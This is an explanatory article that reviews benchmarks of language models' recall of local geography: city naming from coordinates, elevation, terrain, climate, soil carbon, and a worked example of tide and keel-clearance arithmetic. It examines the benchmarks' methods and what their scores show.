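*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tests models on individual towns. It has 57,800 questions, 3,400 for each of 17 tasks, with 30% held back for testing. The places come from GeoNames, a public database, and all have more than 15,000 inhabitants. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral, without tools and with step-by-step reasoning off or set low where the software allowed it.

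Nine of the tasks are essentially calculations. They cover converting coordinates between formats and map projections, finding distances, bearings, directions and intermediate points, measuring areas, drawing a box around a set of points, and simplifying a route. The reference answer for distance, for example, comes from the haversine formula, which treats the Earth as a sphere of radius R = 6,371 kilometres:

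d = 2R × arcsin √[sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2)]

Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude and Δ is the difference between the two points. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on distances, but nine of the 14 models scored zero on polygon areas. GPT-4.1 named the correct method for one Australian polygon of about 370,000 square kilometres but answered 2.2 million, the kind of error a calculator would fix.

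The other eight tasks require geography. Models had to name the city at a coordinate, choose between places with the same name, judge directions and distances between named towns, spot the odd one out, say whether a town lies on a route, group towns by continent, and classify terrain. Twelve of the 14 models did better on these tasks overall than on the calculations. The other two, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, were strong enough at arithmetic to do better on the calculations.

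### Right country, wrong town

The average over the geography tasks hides one very low score. When the question was simply which city lies at a pair of coordinates, the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got 23.0% right, and the average was 7.3%. Truong and colleagues also checked whether each answer had at least the right province or country:

| Model | City | Province or state | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
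| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 23.0% | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.1% | 69.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 61.7% | 85.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 3.6% | 48.9% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8% | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 26.4% | 59.4% |

Model size helped much more with countries than with cities. Qwen3-235B has about 29 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but still named fewer than 3 cities in 100. GPT-5.1 is missing here because the paper lists its city score as 2.5% in one table and 12.9% in another, apparently because one table swaps its score with GPT-5-mini's.

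The wrong answers were often bigger places nearby. For a point in Emure-Ekiti, Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a city roughly 35 kilometres away. Truong and colleagues credit it with the right state, but Emure-Ekiti is in Ekiti State and Akure is the capital of Ondo State. Such errors could easily mislead users, because a real city in the right part of the country looks like a correct answer.

In another task, models averaged 99.5% when picking which of four places with the same name was at the given coordinates. The candidates were typically in different countries or regions, so coarse knowledge was enough. A tester who used only this task would conclude that models read coordinates almost perfectly.

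The scoring for cities is strict. GeoNames represents each town as a single point on the map, and an answer that names the town next door gets no credit. The answer to one sample question is Canidelo, a suburb across the river from Porto, and "Porto" would presumably count as wrong although it's only about 5 kilometres away. A score based on distance would have been more useful, since the right province may well be enough for a question about average summer temperature but won't be enough for one about the height of a street above a river.

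On the other hand, the places in GPSBench are towns that people have written about. It has no mountain passes, reefs or stretches of open water, where people most need a height or a depth. All 14 models also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much stronger in general and may well beat 23%.

Truong and colleagues also moved some of the points at random, by typical distances of 10 metres to 1 kilometre, and accuracy hardly changed. We would expect the same result if models located points very roughly, so it seems too weak to show "genuine coordinate understanding rather than memorization", as they claim. A kilometre is about 0.01 degrees, so the move would rarely affect a model that used only the first decimal place, and it almost never puts a point in another country. The test was also noisy, because they moved the points in different questions by different distances. Accuracy on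 provinces rose by 5.5 percentage points when the points moved about 10 metres, which can't be a real effect of moving them.

Another of their checks is better evidence that the models hadn't memorised GeoNames. They gave models a town's name and latitude and asked for its longitude, accepting any answer within 0.1 degrees, which is at most 11 kilometres. The average score was 8.3% and the best was 12.4%.

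### The regional gap

Averaged over the 14 models, the share of cities named correctly was 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. The other regions fell in between:

| Region | Cities named correctly |
|---|---|
| North America | 14.7% |
| Western Europe | 11.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 8.3% |
| Oceania | 8.0% |
| South America | 6.7% |
| Southeast Asia | 5.9% |
| Middle East | 5.0% |
| Africa | 4.5% |
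| East Asia | 3.8% |
| South Asia | 2.6% |

Truong and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, which is plausible because the web covers some regions more than others. Scores for distance calculations varied much less, from 74.6% in Oceania to 83.3% in the Middle East, so models weren't simply worse at handling numbers from some regions.

Training data may not explain all of the difference between regions. In the thinly populated parts of North America, a model can be 20 kilometres out and still name the right town, because there is no other town nearby. In the Ganges plain, there could be several towns of over 15,000 people within that distance. The questions were also all in English, and English spellings of Indian and Chinese place names vary. A tester would need to measure the error in kilometres to separate these causes.

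The size of the gap also depends on the task. When the task was to choose between places with the same name, accuracy was at least 97% in every region with enough data to score. So a chatbot can be equally good at recognising that a point is in India or in Canada, but several times worse at locating it within India than within Canada.

### Whose label for the terrain?

One GPSBench task comes close to testing knowledge of local physical facts. Models must identify the terrain at given coordinates from six options, including urban, mountain, desert, and river or lake. They averaged just over 60%. GPT-5.1 scored highest at 72.6%, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 20.7%, little better than guessing.

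Truong and colleagues picked well-known places whose terrain they considered unambiguous, such as the Sahara and the Himalayas, rather than taking labels from a land-cover map. They checked their labels against satellite images and OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map of the world. They count a place as mountain if it is above 2,000 metres and as coastal if it is within 5 kilometres of the sea.

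The paper gives the same coordinates in the centre of Brisbane two labels, coastal in its summary of tasks and urban in its sample prompt. By the 5-kilometre rule the location isn't coastal, because the bay is more than 10 kilometres away. A large river runs through the centre, so "River/Lake" would be a defensible answer, but it would still be marked wrong. A categorical label doesn't show how wide an area it covers, much like a single depth for a 400-metre cell.

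The regional pattern is different here, with models scoring 60.4% in Africa and 50.3% in Western Europe. The hand-picked places may be easier in one region than in another, so we can't conclude that models know African terrain better. But the scores do show that wealth and web coverage don't predict every kind of geographical score. The score also can't replace a test of elevation, because a model can recognise the Himalayas without being able to estimate a particular village's height to within 1,000 metres.

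### Other benchmarks

Three other benchmarks sound similar and measure rather different things.

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces GeoHaluBench, which tests whether models know which places exist, how they connect and what they are like. The benchmark draws on OpenStreetMap and a public database of businesses and landmarks. A typical question asks which option is in Beijing and lists a real Beijing library, an invented café and "None of the other options". The best model, Gemini-2.0-flash, scored 50.3%, compared with 35.5% for random guessing.

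These scores partly reflect answering habits. On Beijing, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 42.9% and Llama-3.1-405B scored 41.3%, but it's hard to believe that a model with half a billion parameters has retained more about the city than one with 405 billion. Models often chose "None of the other options" when one of the places was real, so caution could lower a model's score. The paper also reports lower scores in Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than in better-known cities, but its figures are mixed. GPT-4o-mini scored 46.5% on both London and Kabul, and 47.8% on Sucre.

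*GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tests models on direction, distance and topology (relations such as whether one area borders or contains another). Its questions, about 39,000 in total, come partly from the boundaries of British electoral wards. Two small models, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B, got 52–63% of the questions about one relation right, but less than 35% of those that combined three. They also strongly favoured certain answer options whatever the question, so some of their correct answers were probably luck.

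*GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these benchmarks, with 421,041 questions from twelve existing datasets, but about 85% of the questions are puzzles about invented grids and scenes. Only 87 ask for real coordinates. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 72% on those, but with so few questions, that score could easily be 10 points too high or too low.

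GeoBenchLLM reports that writing out intermediate steps before answering raised Qwen3-8B's score from 23% to 53% on a puzzle about relative positions, but only from 39% to 43% on real coordinates. This makes sense, since a model can work out that A is north-west of C from the positions of both relative to B, but it can't work out a town's longitude by reasoning if it never learned it in training. GPSBench's low reasoning settings therefore probably lowered scores less on naming cities than on calculating areas.

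In *LocalBench*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) found a related split on questions about American counties. The best models reached 56.8% on narrative questions but stayed below 15.5% on numerical ones. Local physical facts are mostly numbers, so a model that describes a county fluently may still be a poor source for the county's measurements.

### Can training remove the errors?

The obvious remedy is to train a model on the questions it gets wrong. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, which means that they trained an existing model further, on 34,680 examples from GPSBench. The average over all 17 tasks rose only from 52.7% to 54.1%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled:

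| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Find the geographical outlier | 8.1% | 64.6% |
| Area of a polygon | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Point part of the way along a route | 6.4% | 25.3% |
| Name the city | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Compass bearing | 90.5% | 78.2% |
| Choose between same-named places | 99.7% | 82.6% |
| Direction from one named town to another | 42.5% | 22.9% |
| Group towns by continent | 99.7% | 74.5% |

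They interpret this as a trade-off in which the model gets better at calculation and loses some of its knowledge of the world. That may be part of it, but it doesn't explain why bearings, which are also calculations, got worse. The biggest gain was on the outlier task, where the original model scored 8.1%, although guessing among five towns would give 20%. Perhaps it had been answering in an unsuitable form and the training fixed that. After training, the score for directions between towns was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which looks more like a bad answering habit than forgotten geography. With only one model and one training run, it's difficult to say more.

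The row for naming cities matters most for local facts. The training set included 2,040 examples of this task, but the score rose by less than one point, because learning the names of some towns doesn't teach a model the names of others.

Wang and colleagues seem to have had more success with GeoHaluBench. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements labelled factual or hallucinated. For instance, a factual statement classed a Beijing ramen restaurant as a noodle restaurant, and a hallucinated one classed it as a fast-food restaurant. Their method adapts Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), an existing technique with a setting that controls how far training can change a model's original behaviour. They used a different value of this setting for each kind of question.

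The model's score rose from 35.1% to 48.6%. The paper's headline improvement of 29.6% is a relative increase over the best result from ordinary KTO, which was 37.5%. But the model's score on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 63.8%.

It isn't obvious what the model learned. No training example was identical to a test question, and reading about one café can't teach a model that another exists. A larger Llama model wrote the fake names for both training and testing, so the smaller one may have learned to recognise the style of an invented name. That would help it reject some made-up places but not locate real ones. A fairer test would use false names from another source, such as real cafés in a different city.

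### A missing link between names and coordinates

Coordinates alone often fail to draw out what a model has learned about a place. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) asked models to estimate population density from coordinates and got poor results. When they added the address and the ten nearest named places, both from OpenStreetMap, the r² of GPT-3.5's estimates (the squared correlation with the true values) was 3.3 times as high. For one point in central Manhattan, the correct rating was 9.0 on a scale up to 9.9. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered 5.2 from the coordinates alone and 9.0 with the address and nearby places.

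Some of that improvement came from the map data themselves, because ten named places within 1.4 kilometres strongly suggest a dense city. But methods that used only the information in the prompt did considerably worse than GPT-3.5, so the names must also have helped the model use something it had learned in training. Such an answer doesn't come from training alone, because it first requires reverse geocoding, which turns the coordinates into a place name.

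GPSBench also includes a small test in the opposite direction, with ten questions where broad geography suggests the wrong answer. For example, models tended to put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, perhaps because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is farther north, at 45.5° against 43.7°. GPT-4.1 got seven of the ten right from the names alone and all ten when the prompt included coordinates. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with models being able to use both names and coordinates while having trouble converting between them.

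Decoupes and Guille asked 29 open models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in mainland France, in English and in French. The best, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, was off by 87 kilometres on average. That's far better than always giving the middle of the country, which would be off by a few hundred kilometres. But it's still useless for heights in the Alps, because within 87 kilometres of Grenoble there are towns in the Rhône valley at under 200 metres and a summit at over 4,100 metres.

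Some of the error arose because several models left the minus sign off western longitudes in France, which lies on both sides of the Greenwich meridian. This mistake would move Brest, on the Atlantic coast, about 660 kilometres east to Champagne, far inland. Such large errors raise the mean, so the typical error may be smaller than the mean suggests.

Decoupes and Guille found that a probe read coordinates much less accurately from compressed models. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantization, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The probe did no better on models with 70 billion or more parameters at 4 bits per weight than on 7- or 14-billion-parameter models at 16 bits. A compressed model running on a laptop will probably do worse on geography than the published scores for the full version.

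### Could the weights hold every hillside?

Training might seem unable to solve the problem at all, because fine local detail wouldn't fit in a language model. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. An elevation model of all that land, with cells 30 metres wide (900 square metres each), has about 166 billion cells. At 8 bits per cell, the heights take up 166 billion × 8 ≈ 1.3 trillion bits.

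Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold about 2 trillion bits, and heights alone would fill two-thirds of that. The remaining third would have to hold water depths, soils and flood zones, as well as languages, law, medicine and programming.

Eight bits per height is also a low allowance. It gives 256 possible values, which would be about 36 metres apart if spread evenly over the roughly 9,300 metres between the shore of the Dead Sea and the top of Everest. Storing heights to the nearest metre would take 14 bits each, or 2.3 trillion bits in all, which is more than the whole model could hold. Using 10-metre cells would mean storing nine times as many heights.

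But terrain compresses well. The ground 30 metres away is usually at nearly the same height, so a program can store the difference from one cell to the next instead of the full height. If the differences took 3 bits each on average, the total would fall to 0.5 trillion bits, a quarter of the model's capacity. Allowing errors of a few metres would reduce it much further, especially over plains and ice sheets, and larger models would have more room. So the storage estimate doesn't rule out the weights holding a decent elevation model of the world, but storing one would use a lot of capacity for little benefit, since a map tool can look up the height from an ordinary file.

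A stronger objection is that training text doesn't contain the data. Most 30-metre cells are field, forest or desert that nobody has described in a sentence. GeoNames lists roughly 12 million places, and even if someone had written down the height of every one, that would cover only about one land cell in 14,000. A single mention may also be too little for a model to learn a height reliably. Allen-Zhu and Li got their two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and closer to one bit at 100 appearances.

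Developers could add the elevation grids to the training text as lists of coordinates and heights. Otherwise, if no text describes a cell, a model has to estimate the cell's height from what it has learned about the surrounding region. That estimate may be only a metre or two off in the Dutch polders, but it could be off by hundreds of metres in a gorge.

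## How well do text-only models recall elevation, terrain and climate?

Austria has both flat farmland and deep Alpine valleys, so it is a good place to measure how accurately models estimate elevation. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a grid of 840 points across the country, 10 kilometres apart. Each model received the coordinates of each point and estimated its elevation five times, without tools. The study used the median answer.

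### Heights across Austria

| Model | Bias | Standard deviation | RMSE | Largest overestimate | Largest underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −114 m | 344 m | 362 m | 1,240 m | 1,314 m |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −44 m | 394 m | 396 m | 1,781 m | 1,765 m |

Both models' answers were too low on average. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread around that average, and the RMSE follows from the two:

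RMSE = √(bias² + standard deviation²)

GPT-4o's answers were 114 metres too low on average, and its errors had a standard deviation of 344 metres, which gives an RMSE of √(114² + 344²) ≈ 362 metres. Gemini had a smaller bias, but its individual answers were typically further off. Correcting the bias would hardly help either model. Adding 114 metres to every GPT-4o answer would lower its RMSE only to 344 metres.

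Austria rises from about 115 metres in the east to 3,798 metres at the top of the Grossglockner, so errors of this size leave the broad shape of the country recognisable. But they're far too large for someone choosing between two mountain passes. Judging by the paper's repeated questions about the position of an Innsbruck monument, a person who asks only once would probably also see more scatter.

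Part of the error comes from the reference data. Abbasi and colleagues asked about the height of a single point, but they reduced the official elevation model from 10-metre cells to one median height per 10-kilometre cell. Suppose the heights in an Alpine cell range evenly from 600 to 2,600 metres. A model that gave the exact height of random points there would still have an RMSE of about 577 metres (2,000/√12) against the median. The test therefore can't show how wrong either model was in the mountains.

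The coarse cells are a weaker explanation for the underestimate. Half the ground in a cell is above the median height and half is below, so correct answers should fall above and below it about equally often.

Abbasi and colleagues report that both biases are statistically significant. GPT-4o's is about 10 standard errors from zero and Gemini's is 3.4, where a standard error is the typical random error in an average. But their test treats the error at each point as independent, and a model that puts one Alpine cell too low will probably put its neighbours too low too. If the grid held only a quarter as many independent errors, those figures would halve. GPT-4o's underestimate would still be clear at about 5 standard errors, but Gemini's, at 1.7, could easily be due to chance.

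The models may have made some of the elevation errors because they misplaced the points. On the same grid, GPT-4o named the correct federal state for 81% of the points and Gemini for 86%. In the state of Salzburg, GPT-4o did so for fewer than half of the points. The state and elevation questions were separate, so a wrong state doesn't prove that the model also misplaced the point in the elevation test, but this seems likely to have happened at some points.

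An earlier test sounds more favourable. In *GPT4GEO*, Roberts, Lüddecke and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for rough heights at ten points along each of three straight lines in the Alps and northern Italy. They compared the profiles by eye with Copernicus, the European Space Agency's elevation model, and concluded that GPT-4 had "a good sense of the elevation" there. Because the test used 30 points and gave no error figure, it mostly shows that GPT-4 could distinguish the Alps from the plain.

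### Newer models and slope

OpenAI and Google have both replaced the models in the Austrian test, and no published test appears to measure how well 2026 models recall elevation or slope. *GeoHeight-Bench* (2026) tests models that estimate heights from satellite images instead of recalling them. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues include numeric questions in GeoBenchLLM, but they pool quantities such as population, area and height. GPT-OSS-120B's median error on one set of these questions is about 6,100, which has no unit and doesn't show how well the model recalls heights. The terrain task of Truong and colleagues asks for a category instead of a number.

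The newest models may well recall heights much better than GPT-4o did, but slope would still be difficult because it depends on the small difference between two heights. A hillside that rises 30 metres over a horizontal distance of 100 metres has a slope of about 17 degrees. If a model's heights for the top and the bottom each have a typical error of 20 metres, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the rise is √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 metres. The calculated slope could easily be 1 degree or 30 degrees. Errors of 20 metres would be much smaller than those in the Austrian results, but still too large to tell a gentle path from a dangerous one.

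If both heights are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel in the slope. That often happens with neighbouring cells in a surveyed elevation model. It might happen with a language model too, but the model could also give the same height for both points, which makes the slope zero.

### July temperatures

The evidence on climate is much better. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 land points spaced one degree apart. The reference values came from ERA5, a global dataset that European forecasters make by rerunning a weather model over past decades and correcting it with observations. Each prompt gave the coordinates and, where available, the country, state or region, and city, and told the model to return only a number. The researchers asked each question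 ten times and averaged the answers.

GPT-5 had the lowest RMSE, 3.49 °C, and most other models were between 3 and 6 °C. The highest, 10.20 °C, came from a version of ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained specially on climate texts. Extra training on climate texts doesn't seem to teach a model the average temperature of particular places.

Kuznetsov and colleagues note that errors of a few degrees are comparable to those of physical climate models, but that the two kinds of error have different causes. The comparison makes language models look better than they are, because a climate model has to calculate temperatures from the physics of the atmosphere, while a language model can learn them from web tables of July averages for thousands of towns.

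GPT-5 was much more accurate at low altitudes. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. A positive bias means the answers were too warm.

| Altitude | Share of points | GPT-5 RMSE | GPT-5 bias | GPT-OSS 120B RMSE | GPT-OSS 120B bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.93 °C | −0.14 °C | 3.07 °C | −1.39 °C |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.30 °C | +0.61 °C | 3.27 °C | −0.34 °C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.11 °C | +1.50 °C | 3.44 °C | +0.21 °C |
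| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.23 °C | +3.76 °C | 4.28 °C | +0.89 °C |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.49 °C | +7.27 °C | 5.58 °C | +3.02 °C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.66 °C | +10.64 °C | 7.37 °C | +5.12 °C |
| 3,000–3,500 m | 0.6% | 12.44 °C | +10.92 °C | 9.45 °C | +6.95 °C |
| 3,500–4,000 m | 0.5% | 11.24 °C | +8.58 °C | 10.29 °C | +5.41 °C |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.29 °C | +9.47 °C | 9.47 °C | +5.68 °C |

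Below 500 metres, GPT-5's temperature estimates have an RMSE of 1.93 °C, which is good enough for most purposes, such as packing for a summer holiday. Above 2,500 metres the RMSE is over 11 °C, mostly because the estimates are consistently too warm. The paper's text describes all the GPT-5 models as too cold, but its results table gives GPT-5 an overall bias of +0.88 °C, and the figures by altitude agree with the table.

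### A mountain with a valley's temperature

Air usually gets colder with height, by about 6.5 °C per kilometre on average. At that rate, GPT-5's bias between 2,500 and 3,000 metres corresponds to

10.64 / 6.5 ≈ 1.6 kilometres of height.

The model's July temperature for a point at 2,750 metres would, on average, suit a place at about 1,100 metres. If the true July average were 5 °C, a typical answer would be nearly 16 °C. The equivalent height difference, about 1.65 kilometres here, depends on how quickly temperature falls with height, which varies from place to place. It would be 2.1 kilometres at 5 °C per kilometre and 1.3 kilometres at 8 °C per kilometre.

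The model may recall the temperature of the nearest town without adjusting it for altitude, though Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It fits the way people write about mountains, since valley towns have weather stations, tourist offices and Wikipedia articles with climate tables, while most slopes above them have none of these. The prompt may have increased the error by naming a city next to the coordinates. GPT-4o may have underestimated heights in Austria for the same reason, by tending to give the height of a village in the valley.

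Greenland complicates this. The grid has one point per degree, and lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles, so a grid cell at 75° north has about a quarter of the area of one at the equator. The researchers didn't weight the points by area, which gives the far north more influence than its size justifies. The Greenland ice sheet is very large and much of it is above 2,000 metres, so it probably supplies many of the points between 2,500 and 3,000 metres, where GPT-5's estimates were notably too warm. The ice sheet has no valley towns, but the model may have given something like the temperature of the coastal towns, where July is well above freezing.

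ERA5 also has coarse cells, so its temperature can be wrong for a given point on a sharp peak or in a narrow valley. But the interior of Greenland and much of the Tibetan plateau are far smoother than the Alps, and a mismatch of 1.6 kilometres there is too large for smoothing to explain.

Adding the altitude to the prompt would be a fairly easy way to test the town explanation. If GPT-5's bias then disappeared, the model must have been able to correct for altitude but hadn't worked out how high the point was. If the bias remained, the model would be failing to apply the correction. Asking it to estimate the altitude before giving a temperature might also help. A user who knows the altitude can make the correction without the model, starting from the July average of a town whose altitude is also known.

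### What the overall score hides

GPT-5's overall RMSE of 3.49 °C overstates its error for lowland towns and greatly understates it for mountains. Each altitude band contributes its squared RMSE times its share of the points to the overall squared error. The points below 500 metres contribute 0.605 × 1.93² ≈ 2.3, and those above 2,500 metres contribute about 5.4, out of a total of roughly 12.4. So the 4% of points above 2,500 metres account for over 40% of the squared error, and the 10% above 1,500 metres account for about two-thirds.

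The model with the better overall score can be the wrong choice for some uses. GPT-OSS 120B has an overall RMSE of 3.67 °C, slightly higher than GPT-5's, but it is more accurate in every band above 1,500 metres, so it would have been the better choice for a mountaineer. Some of that advantage may be luck, because its answers are also colder in the lowlands, and a general cold bias makes a model look better wherever other models are too warm.

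A model can have a low average error and still be very wrong about extreme places, because those places are rare. Suppose a region has nine towns with a July average of 20 °C and one summit at 5 °C, and a model answers 20 °C for all ten. Its average error is only 1.5 °C and its median error is zero, but someone planning to sleep on the summit would get an answer that is 15 °C too warm.

Models also have the least information to recall about such places. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that all of their models overestimated temperatures in places with July averages below 10 °C. Many of those places are high or far north, so altitude may not be the only cause. An estimate based on the surrounding region is least accurate for places unlike their surroundings.

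### Place names help some models

Kuznetsov and colleagues also ran 13 configurations without the place names, leaving only the coordinates. They report that RMSE rose by 27% on average, but the figures in their results table give an average of about 18%. Either average is misleading because the configurations fall into two groups. RMSE rose by 22% to 57% in six of them and changed by about 1% or less in the other seven.

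The better models depended most on place names. Without them, GPT-5-mini's RMSE rose from 3.68 to 5.57 °C, and that of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 4.49 to 7.05 °C. The seven configurations that barely changed had RMSEs of at least 5.5 °C even with the names, so the names probably weren't helping them much. GPT-5 wasn't tested without names, so its accuracy from coordinates alone is unknown. Someone who copies coordinates from a phone should probably add the name of the nearest place, and the altitude if they have it.

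### The right amount of warming in the wrong places

The same researchers asked models how much the average July temperature had changed at each point between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C of warming, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5. But its answers for individual points had almost no correlation with the warming ERA5 shows there. Mistral-small-3.1, a smaller model, answered about 0.8 °C nearly everywhere.

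This is what one would expect if the models had learned the global figure, which articles about climate change often repeat, but very little about individual places. Few people outside research write down how much July has warmed at one spot. ERA5's own local trends are less certain in the earlier period, when there were fewer observations, which could have lowered the correlation somewhat but seems unlikely to have hidden a strong one. A user who asks how much their valley has warmed may therefore get roughly the global average, presented as if it were the local figure.

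### Rainfall and built-up land

Newer models are good at telling wet places from dry ones. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested six decision models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Decision models are language models that assign a probability to each of a set of possible answers instead of writing text. The models rated 2,000 populated places from 0.0 to 9.9 on annual rainfall, average temperature and other quantities, relative to populated places worldwide.

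The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the places in the right order and around 0 if its order is random. For rainfall, the six models scored 0.70 to 0.75 from coordinates alone and 0.87 to 0.94 from place names. For temperature, they scored 0.82 to 0.88 from coordinates and 0.91 to 0.96 from names.

These scores are high, but they don't measure error in millimetres or degrees. Suppose three towns get 400, 800 and 1,600 millimetres of rain a year, and a model answers 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is right, even though the figure for the driest town is 2.5 times the true value. Worldwide rankings also include many easy comparisons, such as a town in the Sahara against one on the Norwegian coast. All 2,000 places are populated, so the test leaves out most of the high ground where GPT-5 did badly.

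The models were much worse at judging how built-up a place was from its coordinates. Five of the six scored between 0.24 and 0.36, probably because built-up land can give way to fields within a kilometre or two, while rainfall usually changes more gradually. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.67, nearly as high as its 0.76 from place names. This suggests that some newer models can connect coordinates with places much better than the models in GPSBench, although a model can achieve a high rank correlation over the whole world without finding the right street.

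In a harder task, models had to identify the land use or type of building at a pair of coordinates, choosing from 62 categories. For one point in rural Maryland, the right answer was "burial site". The four open models got at most 4.4% right, against 1.6% for random guessing. These low scores aren't surprising, since few people could do better without a map. A small program that Wongso and colleagues used for comparison got 17.2% from coordinates alone, but its developers had trained it on other locations from the same collection, so it could have learned which kinds of site the collection tended to include in each region.

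### Carbon in Australian soil

Soil varies over much shorter distances than July temperature. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from that year, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 308 Australian paddocks. They asked each model for the organic carbon in the top 10 centimetres of soil, in grams per kilogram. This carbon comes mainly from decayed plants and affects how well soil holds nutrients.

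The reference values came from soil samples, usually taken within a 25-metre square, so this test mostly avoids the problem of comparing a point with a large cell. The models had no tools, and the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or set it to its lowest level.

Given only the location and depth, the models had average absolute errors ranging from 8.8 grams per kilogram for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 11.5 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The median paddock had 18.0, so a typical answer could be wrong by half the true value or more. Still, the models had learned something useful, since guessing the median of paddocks in other regions gave an average error of 13.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cheng and colleagues withheld each region's data from the guess, while the models' training text might have covered soils in any of the regions.

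Giving the models other measurements from the same soil, such as its nitrogen content, acidity and density, lowered the errors to between 3.6 and 10.0. Carbon and nitrogen tend to rise and fall together in soil, so the models may have been able to estimate carbon largely from the nitrogen figure alone. A conventional statistical model given the same measurements had an error of 3.1, slightly lower than that of the best language model. A farmer who already has laboratory results can therefore get a decent estimate from some chatbots, but its accuracy is mainly due to those results.

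Cheng and colleagues also asked models which of two paddocks had more carbon, again giving them the soil measurements. The models were right 97% to nearly 100% of the time when the difference was large. For the 52 pairs with similar values, accuracy fell to between 59% and 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing. High rank correlations for rainfall could hide the same weakness, because a worldwide list of places contains far more large differences than small ones.

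Repeating a question did not reliably expose errors. Mistral Medium 3.5 often gave nearly the same number 20 times in a row, but it had the largest average error of the seven models.

Even with every measurement supplied, a change of units caused mistakes. To get the tonnes of carbon in a hectare, the models had to apply this formula, which the prompt gave them:

carbon per hectare = concentration × soil density × depth × (1 − share of stones) × 0.1

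For a concentration of 18 grams per kilogram, a density of 1.3 grams per cubic centimetre, a depth of 10 centimetres and no stones, the answer is 18 × 1.3 × 10 × 0.1 = 23.4 tonnes. Six of the seven models got at least 93% of such problems right when there were no stones and the units matched the formula. Changing one unit lowered the accuracy of those six by 22 to 45 percentage points. For example, 18 grams per kilogram equals 1.8%, and a model that put 1.8 straight into the formula would report 2.3 tonnes, a tenth of the right amount. A calculator program that converts the units first would avoid this error, but it can't correct a concentration that the model has recalled wrongly.

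The models' recall was least accurate for unusual soils. The paddocks ranged from 1.1 to 93.0 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil, and the models' answers for the richest ones were consistently too low. Supplying the other soil measurements reduced this bias for most models but didn't remove it. A farmer with exceptionally carbon-rich soil is therefore likely to get an answer too close to the value for an ordinary paddock.

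## How well do models answer questions about water depth and tides?

A skipper who asks a chatbot how deep the water will be over a sandbar at two o'clock needs several numbers, unlike a farmer asking about soil carbon, who needs only one. The chatbot can get any of the skipper's numbers wrong.

### From the chart to the keel

The depth of water at a given moment is the charted depth plus the height of the tide, as long as both use the same vertical datum. Subtracting the boat's draught, which is how far it reaches below the waterline, leaves the clearance under the keel:

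clearance = charted depth + height of tide − draught

Suppose a yacht with a draught of 2.0 metres has to cross a bar with a charted depth of 1.0 metre. High water is at noon, 5.4 metres above the chart's zero, and low water comes about six hours later at 0.6 metres. The skipper wants to cross at 2 p.m. Navigators often estimate heights between high and low water with the rule of twelfths, which assumes that the sea falls by 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 twelfths of the range in successive hours. The range here is 4.8 metres, so a twelfth is 0.4 metres. After two hours the sea has fallen three twelfths, or 1.2 metres, and stands at 4.2 metres:

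1.0 + 4.2 − 2.0 = 3.2 metres of clearance

Now suppose the noon high water came from a chatbot, and the real one was at 10 a.m. By 2 p.m. the sea has been falling for four hours and has dropped nine twelfths, or 3.6 metres, to 1.8 metres:

1.0 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 0.8 metres of clearance

The two-hour error leaves the yacht with 2.4 metres less water. It still floats if the chart is right. If the bar has grown by a metre since the survey, the yacht runs aground, but with the correct tide time it would have had 2.2 metres to spare even then. In a zone of confidence graded B, the bar could be a metre shallower than charted even if it hasn't changed since the survey.

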